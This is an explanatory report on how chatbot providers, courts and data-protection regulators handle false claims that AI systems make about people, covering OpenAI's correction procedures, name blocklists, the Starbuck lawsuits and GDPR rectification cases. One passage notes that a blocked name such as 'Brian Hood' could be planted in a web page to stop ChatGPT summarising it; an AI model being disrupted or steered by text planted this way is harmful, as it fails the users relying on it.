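A person can ask a chatbot's provider to correct a false claim about them. The fullest public account of how a provider responds comes from the investigation of OpenAI by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. Much of that account relies on OpenAI's descriptions of its own procedures, because the regulators tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and stopped testing in May 2024.

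### From complaint to decision

If ChatGPT generates a false claim that a dentist went to prison for fraud, she can write to OpenAI by email or through its privacy portal. OpenAI first tries to confirm that the claim is about her by looking for a specific detail it can verify, such as an email address or phone number, but false accusations seldom include either. If she has a common name and nothing else connects her to the claim, OpenAI won't correct or block it.

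The regulators called this a gap, and OpenAI gave them no figures on how often it can match people to the information they complain about. Readers need much less evidence to make a match. An employer who sees "Jane Smith, a dentist in Leeds" will assume that she is the applicant without needing another detail, such as a phone number.

OpenAI then checks whether ChatGPT produces the claim. It asks the dentist for links to the conversations, but she has none because the conversation is in her patient's account. OpenAI can also ask ChatGPT about her, but a few answers without the claim would be only weak evidence that ChatGPT doesn't produce it.

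She must also give enough detail to show that the claim is wrong. A birth certificate settles a dispute about a birthday, and an official record check could show that she has no convictions, but no document can prove that she never overcharged a patient.

OpenAI decides each case individually, and one factor is whether the person is a public figure. When people ask it to delete information, it generally counts them as public figures if they have a large online presence, usually including a Wikipedia page. It may then refuse, particularly if they have been vocal about the subject. The regulators couldn't get enough evidence to judge how well this works.

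If OpenAI accepts that the claim is false, it may try to fine-tune the model, which means training it further to give a different answer. When that doesn't work, it uses a blocklist to keep the information out of ChatGPT's answers.

### Blocking a name or a single detail

The blocklist's filters are outside the model, so they work whether the claim is a confabulation or comes from the weights. But if they block the dentist's name, ChatGPT also stops giving accurate information about her and about other people with the same name, who never asked for the block.

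A name filter can also miss questions that leave the name out. In the earlier example, a claim held in the weights reached 18 people a month. If one conversation in ten describes the dentist without naming her, the claim still reaches about two people a month, or 22 a year.

ChatGPT users found this kind of block by accident at the end of November 2024. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that ChatGPT ended the conversation whenever a prompt contained the name "David Mayer". It did the same when a user wrote the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to reverse it, which suggests that a filter checked answers as well as prompts.

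Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists five more names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Hood and Turley had complained about false accusations. Scorza, an Italian data-protection expert, had written about using European law to make OpenAI delete his data. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, hadn't asked for a block and apparently didn't know why his name was on the list. Turley told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him, so people could apparently be blocked without knowing it.

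Within days, ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again, although the other names still caused errors, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. When someone asked who he was, it replied that the name could refer to several people, Entrepreneur reported. Techdirt guessed that the block, which affected every David Mayer, was for a theatre historian mistaken on terrorist watch lists for a member of the Islamic State group.

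Blocks can also outlast the errors that led to them. In 2023, about a month after Hood threatened to sue, a Techdirt commenter reported that ChatGPT failed on Hood's name. It still did in December 2024, after OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5, the model that had most likely made the false claim about him. Willison (2024), in *3rd December 2024*, notes that the block didn't affect the API, so another company's app could still use the same model to discuss Hood.

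If a name stops a chatbot from responding, other people can use that name to interfere with it. For example, someone might have been able to stop ChatGPT from summarising a web page by adding "Brian Hood" to the text.

OpenAI has since told the Canadian regulators that it can block one detail about a public figure and leave the rest. With such a filter, ChatGPT could have described Hood's work as mayor without mentioning the invented conviction. The regulators welcomed this. However, a false claim is harder to filter than a name, because it can be worded in many ways. A filter for "convicted of bribery" could miss "went to jail for paying off officials", or a new answer that accuses him of fraud. A broader filter might also remove the true statement that he exposed the bribery.

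OpenAI described this option only for public figures. A private person may still have to choose between being misrepresented and disappearing from ChatGPT's answers.

### Searching before answering

OpenAI can also respond to a correction request without changing the model. It can make ChatGPT more likely to search the web when a prompt is about that person, and to use the results in its answer. OpenAI told the regulators that this effectively deals with the risk of inaccurate answers. The regulators accepted it, together with OpenAI's other measures, as an adequate way to correct what ChatGPT says about people.

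That seems generous, because the regulators say in the same report's discussion of accuracy that ChatGPT doesn't always search and that the search feature therefore doesn't fully address their concerns. The nudge should make a search more likely for someone who has complained, but the regulators' tests ended too early to measure how often it works.

Search is most useful when the model has made something up and accurate pages exist. It may have ended the false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen. If the false claim came from a web page, prompting the model to search could make things worse by sending it back to that page. A search could also return pages about a different person with the same name.

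Using web search to correct errors may also reduce privacy. When the regulators put the same questions to both models, GPT-4 with web search disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5 without it. Someone who asks OpenAI to correct one mistake could therefore find that the chatbot reveals more about them to strangers. OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information even when that information is available online, which should limit the risk.

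### Why OpenAI doesn't untrain its models

OpenAI told the regulators that it isn't currently feasible to reverse a model's training to delete one person's data. Training adjusts billions of weights repeatedly, and each adjustment depends on the ones before it, so the influence of any one document spreads through the weights and mixes with the influence of others. OpenAI also has no record of which documents changed which weights.

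This is a good explanation of why OpenAI can't remove a document from a trained model. OpenAI may still be able to change what the model says about someone, because model editing and unlearning don't need such a record, although neither is reliable. Fine-tuning, which OpenAI says it may try first when it confirms an error, also changes the weights.

The regulators had recommended that OpenAI untrain its models on Canadians' data it had collected without consent, or show why it couldn't. Either way, they wanted it to keep that data out of future models. They accepted that it may be almost impossible for OpenAI to guarantee that a false statement will never reappear, and that blocking might be the only workable alternative. They still found that OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because it hadn't given people a way to have their information corrected or deleted.

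OpenAI can do more about models it hasn't trained yet. When it grants a deletion request, it adds the person's verified details, such as their name, to a list of information to exclude from future training. It has also built a tool that masks identifying information in training text, including private people's names, whether or not they have complained. If the tool masked the dentist's name in an article about a fraud trial, the model could learn about the trial without linking it to her.

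This filter may well be OpenAI's best remedy for a claim stored in a model's weights, but it takes effect only when OpenAI releases a new model. The filter has to recognise the dentist as a private person, and it would also mask her name in the report of her acquittal. A model that has learned nothing about her can still make up a claim about her or find the original article through a web search. OpenAI keeps the unfiltered text, so it has to apply the filter again each time it trains on that text.

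### Findings about models already retired

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada opened an investigation in April 2023 after receiving a complaint, and the joint investigation with the provinces began the following month. According to its *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025. The regulators published their findings on 6 May 2026, almost two years after GPT-3.5 was retired and a year after GPT-4 was.

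Any false claim that existed only in those models' weights was therefore gone from ChatGPT well before the regulators ruled. The investigation mattered more for the correction process. OpenAI presented the search nudge, the filter for single details and the masking tool in its response to the regulators' preliminary report, and all three apply to its newer models.

All four regulators found that OpenAI had failed to give people adequate ways to correct their information. The federal office was satisfied with OpenAI's new measures and commitments, and called the whole matter "conditionally resolved". Quebec's regulator agreed on correction and deletion, but considered the problems with consent and data retention unresolved.

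British Columbia and Alberta have more specific consent rules. Their regulators found that OpenAI had no valid consent for the personal data it had scraped from the web and couldn't obtain that consent. Better handling of correction requests wouldn't solve this problem, because the regulators object to the collection itself.

OpenAI disagreed with the findings but made further commitments, most of them due within three or six months. None of them changes how it handles a request to correct a false answer. But OpenAI agreed to test a rule that could protect people who never make a request. Under this rule, its models would refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' underage relatives, even when that information is online. A similar rule for unsupported criminal accusations could help people who don't know that a chatbot's answers include such accusations against them.

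### Robby Starbuck's complaint against Meta

Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, has sued two companies over false answers that he says continued after he reported them. Starbuck (2025) says in *Robert Starbuck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that the chatbot Meta AI linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He says he was at home in Tennessee that day and has never faced a criminal charge.

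He learned of the claim on 5 August 2024, when somebody posted a screenshot of it on X. He complained publicly to Meta's executives the same day, and his lawyer wrote to the company. The table gives his account of what followed.

| Date | What Meta did | What Meta AI allegedly claimed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 12 August 2024 | Said that it was investigating | He had entered the Capitol and filmed inside, and later faced a misdemeanour charge |
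| 23 August 2024 | Said that it had made "enhancements" and considered the matter closed | No answer cited for this date |
| By 4 December 2024 | Had released a new version of its Llama model in September | Photos and videos showed him at the riot |
| April 2025 | Had stopped Meta AI from answering written questions that named him | He had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct and promoted Holocaust denial |

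The claims in the last row came from Meta AI's voice feature, almost nine months after the first complaint. The block on written answers also failed when Starbuck left his name out of the question. He asked Meta AI who had persuaded IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply to change their diversity policies. The answer named him, and the next answer connected him to the riot.

These are Starbuck's allegations, but Meta conceded part of them after he sued. Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, apologised and said that its fix "didn't address the underlying problem", according to The Hill's *Meta executive apologizes after conservative activist Robby Starbuck sues*.

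If the complaint is accurate, the riot claim was more persistent than a typical confabulation, because several people received it over many months. The details changed, which suggests that the model had learned a false association between Starbuck and the riot and generated new details around it each time. Web pages could also have contributed. The harshest answers came after some prompting. The suggestion that the authorities consider removing his parental rights appeared only after Starbuck asked Meta AI whether, given its earlier answers about him, he was fit to be around children.

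The complaint also contains an example of search correcting an error. When someone asked ChatGPT about the riot, it cited court records and news organisations, found no credible evidence that Starbuck had been there and traced the claim to Meta AI. A chatbot can find public denials like his, but the dentist may have none online.

### Robby Starbuck's complaint against Google

Starbuck's other lawsuit has produced a ruling on how notice can matter in court, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Starbuck alleges that in December 2023 he found that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist, and that he complained on X. He says a Google employee contacted him the same day but told him in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned.

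He sent written notices to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The lawsuit is about 22 statements that he says Google's AI made afterwards, between 14 August and 17 October. Nine of them accuse him of sexual misconduct or assault, four place him at the Capitol riot, and another says he shot a man in the leg. If Google's systems did produce accusations this varied, blocking one would have done little for him.

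*Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reports that Google says Starbuck deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate and hasn't named anyone who was misled. Google doesn't argue that the tools' statements about him are true.

On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss Starbuck's case. At this stage she had to accept well-supported allegations as true and decide only whether Starbuck could conceivably win, so the ruling doesn't establish that any of the alleged events happened.

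Notice matters because Starbuck, like Mark Walters, is a public figure and must prove actual malice, which depends largely on what the company knew. In *Walters*, there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false. Starbuck says Google knew because he had told it. Adams noted that refusing to retract a false statement can support an inference of actual malice.

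She hadn't seen the notices, but she reasoned that they might have listed the same 22 accusations and reached the people at Google who could have stopped those statements. Starbuck will eventually have to prove that the individuals responsible acted with actual malice, and a letter to the legal department may not have reached those individuals.

The ruling also shows that Starbuck had to meet only a low standard. He says that Google's AI told him it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, and Adams accepted that this could be true. The number is probably another invention, because chatbots don't normally have access to other users' conversations. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Adams also left open several new legal questions the case raises.

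For someone like the dentist, the ruling suggests that a dated letter quoting each false claim is better than a general complaint, because the company would find it harder to deny knowing about those claims. A letter about an invented fraud conviction is less useful if the chatbot later accuses her of arson.

### What happened when people complained to other companies

Most of what is known about correction requests at Google, Meta and Microsoft comes from disputes, often as told by the complainant. The cases below may not be typical.

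| Company and complainant | How the complaint reached the company | Response | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Robby Starbuck | Posts on X and a lawyer's letter | Stopped written answers about him | The claims allegedly continued in voice answers |
| Google, Robby Starbuck | Posts on X and notices to its legal department | An employee tried to help and then resigned | He alleges 22 more false statements |
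| Google, two Munich publishers | A lawyer's letter, an email and an online form | Said that it couldn't process the email | A court held Google liable, in a ruling that isn't final |
| Google, Senator Marsha Blackburn | A letter to its chief executive | Withdrew Gemma from AI Studio the next day | Copies of the model stayed in use |
| Microsoft, Martin Bernklau | Contact from a data-protection official | The accusations disappeared | They were back three days later, and Copilot eventually blocked his name |

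Some of these companies handled complaints about AI answers through systems designed for content posted by users. Four days after writing to Meta, Starbuck's lawyer received a reply from a Facebook support address with advice to contact whoever had posted the material. That advice makes sense for a defamatory Facebook post, but Meta's own chatbot had generated these answers.

The complainant's status may also affect the response. Google acted within a day when a US senator complained, while the Munich publishers went to court. The cases aren't closely comparable, because withdrawing a model from a website for developers is much easier than correcting a search product that millions of people use. But a private person is unlikely to get a chief executive's attention and would probably have to use the ordinary form.

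A correction at one company also doesn't change other companies' systems. Meta's lawyer told Starbuck's lawyer that other AI tools were giving similar answers, which Starbuck disputes. If she was right, he would have had to complain to the providers of those tools as well, even if Meta had fixed its own system completely.

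## The right to rectification and why it is hard to enforce

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein a right to rectification, which is a legal right to have false claims about them corrected. (Britain has kept very similar rights in its own version of the law.) Suppose the dentist works in one of these countries, and ChatGPT has told one of her patients that she went to prison for fraud.

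### What the law requires

The duties fall on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process someone's personal data.

| Article | What the controller must do |
|---|---|
| 5(1)(d), accuracy | Keep personal data accurate, and take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay |
| 15, access | Give people a copy of the data it processes about them, with any available information about where the data came from |
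| 16, rectification | Correct inaccurate data about a person who asks, without undue delay |
| 17, erasure | Delete data on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing, unless an exception such as freedom of expression applies |
| 19, notice to recipients | Tell everyone it gave the data to about the correction or deletion, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |
| 12(3), deadline | Tell the person what it has done within one month, or within three for complex or numerous requests, if it explains the delay during the first |

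Since 1995, EU law has required personal data to be accurate, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*. The rules work well for ordinary records. If a bank's file wrongly shows that the dentist missed a loan payment, she can ask for a copy, find the entry and send proof that she paid. The bank then corrects the entry and tells any credit agency that received it. Each of these steps is harder with a language model because it has no entry about her to copy or correct.

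The one-month deadline applies only to the reply, and Article 16 sets no fixed time for the correction itself. OpenAI could add a filter within a month but couldn't train a new model that quickly.

The accuracy rule is also more flexible than the right to rectification. Article 5 requires reasonable steps, and how accurate the data must be depends on what they are for. Article 16, as worded, doesn't limit the duty to reasonable steps, so OpenAI could take every reasonable step and still owe the dentist a correction it can't guarantee.

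### A request to see the data

The dentist would normally start by asking what data the company holds. In June 2023, someone made such a request to OpenAI, asking for a copy of all the personal data it had used to train its models and the names of the third parties it had obtained data from or shared data with. The reply didn't satisfy the person, who complained to the Dutch data-protection authority in October.

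According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), the Dutch authority then passed the complaint to the Irish commission (DPC) in April 2024. The DPC wrote to OpenAI that September, 15 months after the original request. OpenAI then sent the complainant a copy of the personal data it held and more information about how it trains its models. The complainant replied the next day that they were still dissatisfied.

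OpenAI said that its training data doesn't link information to particular people and, unlike a search engine, has no index for finding them. It said it could search for a specific verified detail, such as an email address, but that this wouldn't find everything about the person. It had searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing. It promised to filter the complainant's verified details out of future training and not to train on content from their account.

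The DPC thought this appeared to settle the dispute and asked the complainant to get in touch if they disagreed. It heard nothing, so in May 2025 it closed the case as resolved "in full" and treated the complaint as withdrawn. In their last recorded message, the complainant said they were not satisfied. They may have become satisfied by the time the case closed, or they may have given up after almost two years.

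A search like this would do little to help the dentist, because text that accuses someone seldom includes their email address. Searching for her name would find more, but it would also find articles about other Jane Smiths, whose data OpenAI shouldn't send to her. No search of the training data could reveal a confabulation. She most needs to see the answer in her patient's account.

### Whether a model contains personal data

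OpenAI could satisfy the right to rectification with a filter if the right covers only ChatGPT's answers, but a filter might not be enough if the right also covers the model's weights, which could still contain the inaccurate data.

HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data-protection authority, argued that the right to rectification should apply only to inputs and outputs. Its example was the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"). A model processes this as fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learns how likely one fragment is to follow another in a given context. After "Mü", for example, "ller" is more likely than "he", which would make "Mühe" (effort). The authority argued that such patterns describe language rather than a person called Mia Müller. It contrasted them with a car's identification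 number, which is meant to identify one particular car and can lead to its owner.

Researchers have extracted personal data from models, but the authority doubted that this proved much. Such attacks take expertise, and checking the results requires access to the training data. Under EU case law, information counts as personal data only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort.

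The argument about fragments seems weak. The numbers in a digital photograph also mean nothing one at a time, but together they can show a face. In tests, Staufer found models that linked real people's occupations and birthplaces more strongly to their names than to lookalike names, which is a pattern about a person as well as about language. Nolte and colleagues likewise cite research showing that models store facts, including personal ones. Extraction doesn't always take an expert either. *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* (Pesch, 2025), a submission to Germany's federal data-protection authority, points out that chatbot users can get training data out with a prompt as simple as "Who is".

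Christakis (2024), in *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR*, sums up one popular objection to Hamburg's view as "If it comes out, it must be in there". This is a good argument for widely published facts, such as Donald Trump's birthday, but it fails for confabulations. No training document could have contained the murder story that ChatGPT produced about Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

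In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, took a different position from Hamburg's. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that somebody could extract personal data about the people in its training data, or that ordinary questions could produce such data, even by accident. The Board added that personal data obtained from a model might be inaccurate, because the model infers them statistically.

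The Board's opinion leaves a lot open. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted "case by case" 16 times in it and "may" or "might" 161 times. The Board didn't assess any particular product. Pesch thinks the answer is fairly clear for public, general-purpose models, since researchers keep extracting people's data from them. The Board's test concerns people whose data helped train the model, so someone who never appeared in the training data would have to argue that the false answer is itself personal data.

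The head of Hamburg's authority reportedly abandoned its earlier view at a court hearing in Cologne on 22 May 2025 about Meta's plans to train AI on users' posts. Pesch (2025), in *AI hot mess*, cites two people who were there for this account, one involved on the side suing Meta and the other an independent observer. The official minutes of the six-hour hearing run to three pages and record that he made a statement, but not what he said.

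The dispute matters less to the dentist than it first appears, because she would have had a remedy even under Hamburg's original paper. Under that paper, someone who entered their own name into an organisation's chatbot and got false information could ask for access, rectification and, where applicable, erasure, at least for the chatbot's input and output.

It matters more for downloaded models. On Hamburg's original view, a company that stored a copy of Gemma would have had duties to Senator Blackburn only once its copy processed information about her, for example by answering a question, and not from the moment of download. (This assumes that the GDPR applied to her.)

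Even if the weights contain personal data, the controller may not always have to change them. Pesch says removing data from a model is usually possible but expensive, although providers claim it is impossible. Removing one person's data can also make other people's data easier to extract, so Pesch accepts that a filter may sometimes protect the person well enough.

### Fact, fiction and warnings

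Lawyers also disagree about when a false answer breaks the accuracy rule. In their October 2026 article *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen and Per Meyerdierks start with the more basic question of whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data. They say it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional.

If a patient asks ChatGPT for a comic story in which their dentist robs a bank, nobody should take the story as information about the dentist. But the patient might believe in the robbery if ChatGPT mentions it when asked who the dentist is. Treating only the second answer as personal data seems sensible, but it would exclude few of the answers that damage people's reputations. ChatGPT presented its false claim that Holmen had been convicted of murder as plain biography. A clearly fictional story can also lose its context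 when somebody copies a paragraph from it, so the same words might become personal data later.

Providers also argue that they can't prevent every false statement, because a model's answers depend on probabilities. But in May 2024, a taskforce that the EDPB set up to examine ChatGPT said companies can't use technical impossibility to justify breaking the GDPR's requirements (EDPB, 2024). It also said that warnings about unreliable answers help prevent misunderstandings but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" (quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*, 2024). These views were preliminary, and the national investigations were still open.

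Christakis thinks such a strict approach is a mistake because regulators could fine a company whose chatbot guessed a celebrity's birthday wrong, even if nobody was harmed. Christakis would judge an answer by the system's purpose and by what the provider tells users about its reliability, drawing on provisional guidance from Britain's data-protection regulator. Under that guidance, a model that helps game designers invent storylines can safely attach fictional events to real people, but a model that summarises customer complaints has to do so accurately.

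The law gives this argument some support. Article 5 ties accuracy to the purposes of the processing, and the EU Court of Justice applied the same principle to exam scripts in *Nowak* (2017). A candidate's wrong answers aren't inaccurate personal data, because the script's purpose is to show what the candidate knew.

But judging by purpose doesn't do much to defend a chatbot's answer when someone asks who the dentist is, because the answer is meant to inform the user about her. That makes it more like a summary of a complaint than a game's storyline. The patient also can't use a general warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes to work out which sentence is wrong. Warnings helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's lawsuit in the United States, but his case was about defamation, and the reader already had good reason to doubt the answer.

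Both sides could be partly right, depending on what the provider knows. Before anyone complains, OpenAI can't check everything ChatGPT might write about private people, and the law requires only reasonable steps. Once the dentist identifies a specific accusation and sends proof that it is false, ignoring the complaint is much harder to defend. OpenAI can still block the accusation even if it can't make ChatGPT give the right answer.

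In practice, an AI system often gives no information about the person instead of correcting the false claim. According to GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, the taskforce noted that OpenAI suggests erasure to users when its technology makes rectification too difficult. The dentist might accept erasure, but a block on her name would also hide accurate information about her.

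### Applying the right to each kind of claim

The source of the claim affects whom the dentist should write to and what she can reasonably expect.

| Source | Likely controller | What would count as corrected | Possible proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | The chatbot's provider | The saved answer is gone or marked as false, and new answers don't accuse her | A long run of clean answers, which limits how high the rate can be |
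| Claim held in the weights | The provider, and perhaps every company running a copy | The model gives the right answer, or a filter stops the wrong one | Repeated answers and, if the company shares them, the model's probabilities |
| Web page | The publisher for the page, the search service for its results, the provider for the chatbot's summary | The page is right or no longer appears in searches for her name, and the summary is accurate | The page itself, with documents that contradict it |
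| Attack material | The author or the agent's operator, and sometimes the host | The page and its copies are gone, or searches for her name don't show them | A saved copy, though opinions are hard to disprove |

When the false data is a confabulation, the only copy may be one answer in the patient's account. OpenAI could delete it or add a note, but either would alter a customer's saved conversation. The duty to notify recipients would require OpenAI to search other people's conversations for the accusation and tell those who received it that the dentist disputed it. OpenAI could plausibly argue that this takes disproportionate effort, and its users might not want their conversations searched.

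No test can prove that future answers will never contain the accusation. But if OpenAI asked about the dentist in 3,000 new conversations and no accusation appeared, it could be 95 percent confident that the rate for those questions was below 0.1 percent. With 20 people a month asking about her, that would be less than one exposure every four years on average. The GDPR doesn't set such a threshold, but a regulator could accept the test as evidence that the company had taken reasonable steps. This test would be much more informative than a promise to fine-tune the model, and OpenAI can run it far more easily than she can.

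If the claim is in the weights, the same test can show whether a filter works but not whether the false association is gone from the model. A regulator that treats the weights as personal data could ask the company to test the model with the filter off. Only the company can run that test on a closed model like ChatGPT's, so the dentist would depend on the regulator to demand the results.

When a chatbot draws on web pages, the person it names may have to contact several controllers about the same accusation. A newspaper that published the source article might not have to follow Article 16, because EU countries make exceptions for journalism. If the article is accurate and the chatbot has misread it, as apparently happened to Martin Bernklau, only the chatbot's provider has anything to correct. If the article is wrong, the provider might reply that its summary matches the source. That shouldn't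 be enough, because people have a right to accurate data about themselves, not just to accurate summaries of what others have published.

The obvious controller of attack material is its author. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, but the Court of Justice has held since 2003 that publishing on an open website falls outside this exception. A host can also be responsible, as Russmedia was for the advertisement on its site. But rectification applies only to statements that can be inaccurate, so the dentist couldn't use it to make someone stop calling her insecure.

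People who use a chatbot can become controllers too. An employer who copies ChatGPT's accusation into the dentist's job application file is responsible for that copy. The dentist can ask to see the file and have the entry corrected. This may be the easiest copy of the false claim to fix, if she finds out about it. A neighbour who asks ChatGPT about her out of curiosity and keeps the answer private would normally fall under the household exception.

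If she contests the accuracy of data about her, Article 18 lets her require the controller to restrict their use while it checks them. For a chatbot, this would presumably mean blocking the accusation until the provider had decided whether it was true.

### Removing a false page from searches for a name

The rules for similar requests to search engines are much clearer. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a search engine is a controller for the results it shows, and that people can sometimes ask it to delist a page from searches for their name.

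In *TU and RE v Google* (case C-460/20), two people from a group of investment companies asked Google to delist articles on an American website that criticised the group's business model. They said the articles were false, but Google refused because it couldn't tell whether the articles were accurate.

In December 2022, the court ruled that Google must delist a page if the person shows that the page, or a more than minor part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. The person has to provide only evidence they could reasonably be expected to find, and doesn't need to win a lawsuit against the publisher first. Google doesn't have to investigate the facts itself, and it can refuse if the evidence doesn't make the inaccuracy obvious. The person can then go to a regulator or a court. Once Google knows about proceedings over the page's accuracy, it must warn users about them in its search results.

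The dentist could probably get a page about her prison sentence delisted with just an official record check, but it would be harder with a page accusing her of overcharging patients.

Delisting has limits even when it succeeds. It covers only searches for her name, so "dentist fraud" and the name of her town might still bring up the page. The Court of Justice held in 2019 that EU law doesn't require a search engine to delist worldwide. A delisted page could also already be in a model's training data. Pesch warns that language models can undermine the right to be forgotten, because people can still extract information from them that another company has deleted or delisted.

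Christakis thinks this case law applies to chatbots with some adjustments. A provider could sometimes refuse to remove information about a public figure, but it should make every reasonable effort within its powers to remove the inaccurate parts. But the reasons for protecting search engines fit chatbots less well. Someone else wrote the pages a search engine lists, so the search engine doesn't have to investigate them. When a chatbot adds a false statement of its own, the provider can compare the answer with the sources, as the Munich court pointed out in its ruling on Google's AI Overviews.

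### A wrong birthday and a template reply

People have tried to enforce these rights against OpenAI, with little success so far. In April 2024, noyb filed a complaint with the Austrian data-protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure, because ChatGPT kept getting the person's date of birth wrong. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant.

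Schrems had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date. According to the complaint, which Christakis quotes, OpenAI said it could do this only by blocking all information about him. It refused to do that because he was a public figure and a block would interfere with its freedom to inform and the public's right to be informed. The complaint also alleged that OpenAI hadn't told him what data about him it used to power ChatGPT. OpenAI might have to answer differently now, because it has since told the Canadian regulators that it can block a single detail about a public figure.

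noyb's log of the case, noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows how much of the first year went on procedure. In May 2024, the Austrian authority tried to get the two sides to agree, and said it would otherwise send the complaint to Ireland. The next month, OpenAI sent Schrems a reply to his access request, which noyb considered incomplete. In September, the authority decided that the case wasn't for Austria alone. The Irish DPC passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The log still listed the case as pending in late 2025, about 19 months after noyb had filed it.

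The move to Ireland follows from the EU's one-stop-shop rule. When a company processes data in several countries, the regulator in the country of its main European base takes the lead. OpenAI's main European base is in Dublin.

noyb tried to avoid this when it filed Holmen's complaint in Norway in March 2025. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) names only the American company, OpenAI OpCo, as the respondent, and argues that the decisions about ChatGPT's model are made by the Americans. noyb had found only 22 employees of the Dublin office on LinkedIn, most of them in sales and customer support. The attempt failed. By the end of June 2025, the DPC was in charge of this case too, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing it.

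Holmen first complained to OpenAI himself and received a template reply. His complaint to the regulator relies on the accuracy rule in Article 5 and doesn't invoke the right to rectification. It asks the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false answer and fine-tune its model to produce accurate results about him. It also asks for temporary limits on the use of his data, with notice to everyone who received the answer, and suggests a fine.

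The order to fine-tune may be the hardest of these to justify now, because ChatGPT no longer produces the story. OpenAI could argue that only the saved conversation is left to correct. noyb could reply that a new search feature might only be hiding the problem. The DPC would need to test the model with web search off to settle this, possibly using a model that OpenAI no longer offers.

In an earlier case, the privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik asked ChatGPT for his biography and found it full of errors. According to CPO Magazine, OpenAI also refused to correct them, so he complained to the Polish data-protection authority in August 2023. The authority opened an investigation but warned that it would probably be slow, and it was still open the following spring.

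By March 2026, Poland had still not published a decision. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) found that Italy's regulator was the only one in Europe to have published a final decision about GDPR violations from the period when ChatGPT launched.

Accuracy may not be the DPC's main concern with AI. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) covers its work with companies on AI products from 2021 to 2025. It has chapters on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy or rectification. The report describes voluntary engagement with companies, not how the DPC handles complaints, so it can't be used to predict how the DPC will decide Holmen's case.

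These delays are long compared with the life of a model. In the earlier example, a claim in the weights reached 18 people a month. At that rate, it would reach 360 people over the 20 months that Holmen's complaint had been pending, unless a new model or a filter stopped it first.

### Why Italy's fine didn't survive

In November 2024, Italy's regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Garante had found, among other things, that OpenAI trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis, told people too little about how it used their data, had no age checks and failed to report a data breach properly. The fine was not for refusing to correct a false answer.

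A court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. Its reasoning, which became public on 28 May, concerned which country's regulator had the authority to decide (PPC Land, 2026). When the Garante began investigating in 2023, OpenAI had no recognised European base, so any national regulator could act. On 15 February 2024, the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European establishment. The court held that the Garante should have handed over the case then, because it hadn't yet made a final decision.

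The Garante argued that the one-stop-shop rule covers only continuing violations, and that OpenAI's had ended before the change. The judge rejected this distinction because a court would have to examine the violations before it could decide who was allowed to investigate them. OpenAI had raised ten objections to the Garante's decision. The objection about who could investigate was enough to decide the case, so the court never ruled on whether the company had broken the law.

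When the Garante received the judgment in March, it said it couldn't assess whether to appeal because it didn't yet have the court's reasons. An appeal could restore the fine only if a higher court disagreed about the Garante's authority. Otherwise, the questions about ChatGPT's launch are now for Ireland's data protection regulator to resolve.

Regulators have had more success with quick interventions. The Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data in March 2023. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, within weeks OpenAI had introduced a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age-verification system. The DPC got Meta to put its plans to train on public posts on hold for almost a year. In both cases, the regulator could delay or stop something the company wanted to do, which gave it far more leverage than it would have from a single complaint about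 a false birthday.

### Changing the law or going to court

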